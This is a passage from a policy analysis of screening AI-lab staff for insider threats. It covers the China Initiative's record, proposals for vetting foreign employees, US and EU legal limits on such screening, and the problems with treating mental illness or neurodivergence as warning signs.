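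Many of the disputed cases involved university scientists. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and of leaving income from a Chinese university off his tax returns. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) describes two failed prosecutions. The court acquitted Anming Hu in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen the following January, after 371 days. Rowe, in a 2023 article in the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that almost all of the professors in the cases studied had been convicted of a crime, but that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage.

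Academics publish most of their work and have few secrets to steal, which helps explain that last finding. In Kim's sample, only 3% of cases involved secrets from academic or government research institutions. An AI lab has far more secrets to steal, so the programme's failures at universities do not show that theft from companies is rare.

Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under this name had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He argued that this perception also harmed security by alienating the communities that the Chinese government targets. The department kept prosecuting cases linked to China, but under a strategy that covered several hostile states.

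Grassley (2022) objected in a letter to Olsen that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This figure covers only economic espionage, a narrow offence that always involves a foreign beneficiary. Prosecutors charged only 31 of the 276 defendants in Kim's sample with that offence, and the rest with ordinary trade-secret theft.

Samson links the initiative to a rise in annual departures of Chinese-born scientists, from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 by 2021. But the initiative began eight years into that period, so other causes must explain part of the rise.

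In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies. Lawmakers dropped the instructions in January 2026 after civil rights groups objected. In June Robert Fisher, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, said the country was nonetheless "in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher added that most investigations had not led to charges, so his claim is hard to check from court records.

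### The dispute over foreign staff at AI labs

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including one in the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

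Khawam and Schnabel responded with a plan for vetting foreign staff without excluding them. They would have AI labs copy the "technology control plans" that defence and semiconductor companies use to decide who may see export-controlled technology. The depth of the vetting would depend on how much harm a person's access could cause:

- Most foreign employees would face only checks of their legal status and of government watch lists.
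- People who query unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or hacking, would also face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties.
- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face a still stricter review, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

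The plan is much better targeted than excluding 1,000 people, but the review of contacts could in practice become a nationality test. An engineer from China who phones her parents every week and flies home each year would have both continuing contact and regular travel, as would most recent immigrants. Nobody knows how much more common such contacts are among offenders. The review is easier to defend if it leads to a conversation about possible pressure and also applies to Americans with business interests in the same country.

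Khawam and Schnabel also accept some exclusion. They expect labs to keep Chinese nationals out of certain work, such as tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, because arms-export rules set a policy of denying licences for them. They would still let these employees use the models for other work.

Alfozan's arrest in October strengthened the opposite case. Palmer Luckey, who runs the arms maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens, according to Infobae. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, called foreign nationals' access to AI companies' information a security threat, Mint reported. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already told a court in March that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns about the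 company.

One arrest is weak evidence about Saudi engineers, let alone about foreign staff in general. The complaint also describes conduct that would have been suspicious in anyone. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), cameras recorded Alfozan near the conference room, which he had no authority to use, nearly a dozen times in September.

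Mulligan had argued for giving foreign AI staff a faster route to citizenship instead of excluding them. That would help keep them in the country, but it would not protect their relatives abroad. A more modest bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September would require AI companies that do business with the Pentagon to report how they vet staff and manage threats.

### What American law allows

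A company that wanted to follow Luckey and Maguire's advice would soon run into employment law. Four federal laws set the main limits on private employers:

| Law | What it generally forbids | Main security exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Treating applicants or staff worse because of their national origin | Jobs covered by a security programme under a statute or executive order, if the person has not met its requirements |
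| Immigration and Nationality Act | Rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status | Cases where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability questions and medical tests before a job offer; later tests unrelated to the job | Tests that another federal law requires |
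| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Asking applicants or staff to take a lie-detector test | Government employers, some defence and intelligence contractors, and certain investigations of a specific loss |

A lab cannot use the first two exceptions just because it fears espionage. It can require citizenship for a post that legally needs a security clearance, but not for its whole research staff. However, the protection for citizenship status does not cover most people on temporary work visas, and permanent residents can lose it if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. A company can therefore refuse to sponsor visas for anyone, but if it sponsored Canadians and refused equally qualified Chinese applicants, it would risk a national-origin discrimination claim.

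The disability law limits psychological screening. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the MMPI personality test was a medical examination even when an employer used it to choose managers. A lab therefore can't safely give it to applicants before making an offer. After an offer, it can require a medical test if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it. But if it rejects someone because of a disability, it must show that the reason relates to the job and is a business necessity. An employer may also exclude a person if good evidence shows that their condition poses a serious risk to health or safety, but a general worry about stolen files would not meet that standard.

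The polygraph law allows a private employer to request a test while investigating theft, sabotage or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion and explain it in writing. The employer can't dismiss someone on the result alone.

In California, where most of the leading labs are based, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must also disclose this, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because applicants should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence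 sources, but an applicant who never sees those details cannot point out that they concern someone else with the same name, or that investigators misread a document, as they did in Xi's case.

### What European law allows

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, instead requires employers to have a legal basis before they collect any personal data. Employees' consent is rarely valid, because they can't freely refuse their employer. The company usually has to show that monitoring serves a legitimate interest, that less intrusive measures would not be enough, and that the interest outweighs the employees' privacy. With limited exceptions, it also has to tell employees what it collects and why, so secretly monitoring the whole staff would be very hard to justify.

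The GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. Nationality is not among these categories, but a risk score that used names, languages or birthplaces to infer ethnic origin could fall under the stricter rules. Staff also have a right, with some exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that dismissed people when their risk score passed a threshold would probably break this rule, and having an analyst approve every dismissal without examining it would not change that. National security activities fall outside the GDPR, but a private firm guarding its own secrets can't normally rely on that exemption.

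Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidance, "safety" means protecting life and health, not protecting property against theft. A camera system that searched for nervous employees would therefore be illegal even if it caught thieves. Under the same guidance, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions only from written text, so a company could still search emails for disgruntlement if it met the GDPR's conditions.

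The act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they select applicants, help decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate how people behave at work. An insider-risk score could well fall into this class, particularly if managers use it to discipline staff. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee these systems, keep logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using the systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027.

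### Mental illness and neurodivergence as warning signs

Lists of insider warning signs often include health problems, such as psychiatric conditions, panic attacks and seizure disorders. Some conditions can matter for security. For example, a person in an acute psychotic episode may misjudge what is real, which is one reason the US clearance form includes questions about a few serious diagnoses. But mental illness in general is so common that it is useless for finding offenders.

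Surveys suggest that roughly one American adult in five has a mental illness in a given year. At the invented company that would be about 1,000 people, the same number as in the nationality example. Nobody has shown that mental illness doubles the risk of offending, but if it did, each of them would have a 1 in 600 chance of offending. Flagging them all would catch fewer than two offenders on average, along with nearly 1,000 innocent people.

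Signs of neurodivergence, which covers conditions such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), can look like misconduct. An autistic engineer may work alone at night, avoid small talk, contradict a manager bluntly and react badly when the manager changes her project without notice. A supervisor with a checklist could count these as isolation, odd hours, conflict and disgruntlement, and a scoring system would give her points for each, even though all four have the same harmless cause. Comparing her with her own past behaviour would produce fewer false alarms than comparing her with her teammates, because she has always worked this way.

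American disability law lets an employer enforce the same rules on threats, unauthorised access and deleting files for everyone, even when illness caused the conduct. But the employer may not treat someone as dangerous because of a diagnosis, or because a manager wrongly suspects one.

Using treatment as a warning sign is worse than using illness, because it flags only the people who sought help. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 employees with a mental illness are in treatment. Even if their risk were double everyone else's, the expected number of offenders among them would be less than one. If one in ten stopped treatment for fear of the security team, 50 people would go without care. If untreated illness does raise the risk of an attack, which is the assumption behind the checklists, the company would then face a greater risk than before.

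The US government's clearance guidelines bar officials from drawing a negative conclusion solely because someone has had mental health counselling. A private company could adopt the same rule and tell its staff. It could also keep medical records out of the risk score and use an outside counselling service that reports only how many people attend. In most places, confidentiality rules would still allow a counsellor to warn the company of a serious threat.
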